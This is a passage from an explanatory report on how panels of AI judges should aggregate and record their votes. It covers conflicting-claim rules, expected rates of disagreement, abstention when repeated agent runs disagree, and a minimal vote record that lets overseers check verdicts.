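| Conflicting claims recognised as such | 116 of 150 | 134 of 150 |
| One-sided claims judged correctly | 78 of 100 | 67 of 100 |

The rule looks like a reasonable trade-off in this sample, which has many conflicting claims by design. Such claims are much rarer in the dataset's development set, which has 38 conflicting claims and 427 one-sided ones. If the rule had the same effect rates there, it would prevent about three wrong commitments and lose about 47 correct verdicts. An overseer should adopt it only if hiding a conflict is far worse than reporting one that doesn't exist.

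It is usually better to keep the majority's verdict and report the flag beside it. By Xu's figures, the panel gave 113 one-sided verdicts. A judge had flagged a conflict in 26 of them, so the stricter rule would have withheld those. Of the 26, 13 concerned conflicting claims, compared with 15 of the other 87. An overseer who sent the 26 to a person for review would catch 13 of the 28 conflicts that the majority's verdicts missed, without automatically withholding any correct verdicts.

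Readers cannot detect the 14 unanimous errors from the votes, and confidence helps little. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it took a side on a claim with conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it gave a correct one-sided verdict. Asking judges separately about conflict may help more. Xu tested four newer judges individually and asked each, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. Two answered reliably enough to interpret. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict for only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the claims on which they had correctly taken a side.

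These count as errors only by the dataset's labels, which may be doubtful. Two reviewers independently examined 20 claims. One thought three should keep the label "conflicting" and the other thought two should, but they chose none of the same claims.

### How much disagreement to expect

Reporting every dissent may make a good panel look unreliable. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often independent, equally competent judges would visibly disagree on a yes-or-no question. They count a panel as split if each side has at least two votes, since a lone dissent could be one judge's mistake.

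With 20 judges of competence 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. To avoid a split, at most one judge must be wrong, or at most one right. The chance that at most one is wrong is

0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1 = 0.392

and the chance that at most one is right is negligible. The panel therefore splits about 61% of the time. Smaller panels disagree often too. With competence 0.9, at least one judge dissents on 27% of questions if there are three judges and on 41% if there are five.

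Sasahara and colleagues also found that the judges' competence determines whether splits eventually become more common than correct majorities. At a competence of 0.8 or above, they never do, however large the panel. At 0.7, a split is at least as likely as a correct majority once the panel has 14 judges, and at 0.6 once it has six. Larger panels are not necessarily worse, because most split panels still have a correct majority.

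The size of the majority matters more than the mere fact of a split. If true and false are equally likely beforehand and the majority is ahead by d votes, it is right with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ]

If 14 judges are each right with probability 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes. An 8–6 vote lowers this to 0.845, and a 9–5 vote raises it to 0.967, so an overseer is right to trust a narrow majority less. An overseer who hears only the majority's answer has to use 0.938 in both cases.

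Too little disagreement can also be a warning that the judges are correlated. Fourteen independent judges of competence 0.7 should split on about 95% of questions. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, moderately correlated panels split on 83% and strongly correlated ones on 63%. All 14 judges were wrong on about one question in 2,000 with moderate correlation and one in 66 with strong correlation, compared with an expected one in 20 million or so for independent judges.

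Judges may split less often because they share errors or because many questions are easy, so a low rate of splits does not prove shared errors. If the judges are independent but have competence 0.89 on half of the questions and 0.51 on the other half, their average is still 0.7, and they split on only 73% of the questions. Both causes probably operate in real panels. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were correct on about 29% of the sentence pairs. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy, 67.5% on every pair, would all be correct on about 3%. Some of that difference comes from easy pairs and some from shared errors, which Kohli also found when comparing pairs of similar difficulty.

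Sasahara and colleagues recommend that systems record the votes before combining them and explain to users how much disagreement is normal. They suggest comparing several ways of presenting a split but ran no experiments with users, so it is unclear which works best. They are firm that a minority's warning of a serious risk should remain visible however the split is presented. If two of 20 judges say that a drug combination could be fatal, a patient needs to know, even if the majority is probably right.

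### Answering only when repeated runs agree

Instead of reporting disagreement, a system can decline to answer when it occurs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this with AI agents that searched a set of documents to answer 200 questions. Each agent answered every question ten times. Mehta drew three runs at a time and compared a majority vote with a rule that gives an answer only if all three runs agree. The last column, which follows from the other figures, is the majority vote's accuracy on the questions that the stricter rule leaves unanswered:

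| | One run | Majority of three | All three agree | Questions answered | Majority on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70% |

For three of the models, agreement among runs was a useful sign that an answer was correct, even though majority voting hardly improved accuracy. But the rule left between 38% and 46% of these models' questions unanswered, and the majority vote would have been right on most of them. The rule therefore suits a system that can pass those questions to a person or a better model, rather than one that would leave them unanswered.

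Gemini is an exception, because its unanimous answers were hardly more accurate than its others. The consistency of its actions was a better guide to accuracy. It was right on 86.5% of the questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and on 41.2% of those where they followed four or more. For this model at least, a shared answer may deserve less trust when the runs reached it through different sequences of actions. Some of the difference in accuracy arises because hard questions produce both more varied sequences and more errors.

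No threshold removes the errors a model makes consistently. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of questions had a wrong majority answer even though the runs followed at most two sequences of actions. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. The automatic scoring exaggerates the problem a little because it marked some correct answers wrong over small differences in wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

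Agreement still identified failures better than the models' own confidence did. For the three models Mehta compared this way, a randomly chosen failure showed more disagreement than a randomly chosen success 65% to 74% of the time. Stated confidence was close to chance, at 48% to 55%.

These agents were answering questions, not judging other systems' work, so the percentages may not carry over to AI judges. An overseer can run the same test on any judge, using a few hundred items with known correct answers. Even then, agreement among runs shows only how consistent that one judge is.

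### A minimal record

An overseer can't recover most of this information from the aggregate verdict. Four items are enough for most of the inferences that matter:

| Item in the record | What the overseer can infer from it |
|---|---|
| Each judge's vote on each criterion | Whether any judge's own marks support the verdict, and how narrow each vote was |
| The aggregation rule, including thresholds and tie-breaks | What a pass or a fail means, and whether another rule would have reversed it |
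| Each judge's answer before discussion | Whether the final verdict was new, and how much agreement existed before the judges influenced one another |
| All the scores or probabilities, or their full distribution on a large panel | Whether the judges broadly agreed, and how many were on each side of the pass mark |

The report needs to name the judge who cast each vote, because totals don't show whether the same judge dissented on every criterion. Over many items, named votes also let the overseer estimate how strict each judge is and which judges tend to dissent together. But named votes don't show who is right, so the overseer also needs some items with known answers.

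Even a complete list of votes can mislead a reader who doesn't know the rule for combining them. At MagicSchool, one favourable run is enough for a pass. In Xu's experiment, two votes for "refuted" and one for "conflicting" produce "refuted" under one rule and "conflicting" under the other. An overseer who has both the votes and the rule can recount them under a different rule and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the item is a good candidate for human review.

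Nobody can reconstruct the judges' first answers from their final votes, so the record should store those first answers before any judge sees another's. If the judges speak in turn, like the evaluators of the vaccine claim, the record should also give the order in which they spoke.

If a panel is too large to report every judge's score, it can report how many judges gave each score. If the judges give probabilities, the record should keep those as well as any yes-or-no verdicts the system derived from them. Otherwise, the overseer won't be able to tell a probability of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

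If the judges marked only the criteria, the system should ask for their overall verdicts separately and add them to the record. It should also repeat the runs a few times on close items.

The record should also identify the exact model, the instructions and the service that ran it. Xu found that the same version of gpt-oss-120b, given the same instructions on two services, reached the same verdict on only 217 of 279 claims. Instructions can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 29% of conflicting claims when the instructions explained the label "conflicting" in detail, and on 63% when they gave only its name and a brief definition. An overseer comparing this month's verdicts with last month's could easily mistake such a change for a change in the work being judged.

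The votes take up very little space. Three judges and 45 criteria produce 135 yes-or-no marks, which most systems already create to count them. Users don't need to see them all. For the tax answer, a short notice could read: "This answer passed by a 2–1 vote on each of three criteria: accuracy, completeness and clarity. A different model dissented each time, so no model passed it on all three."
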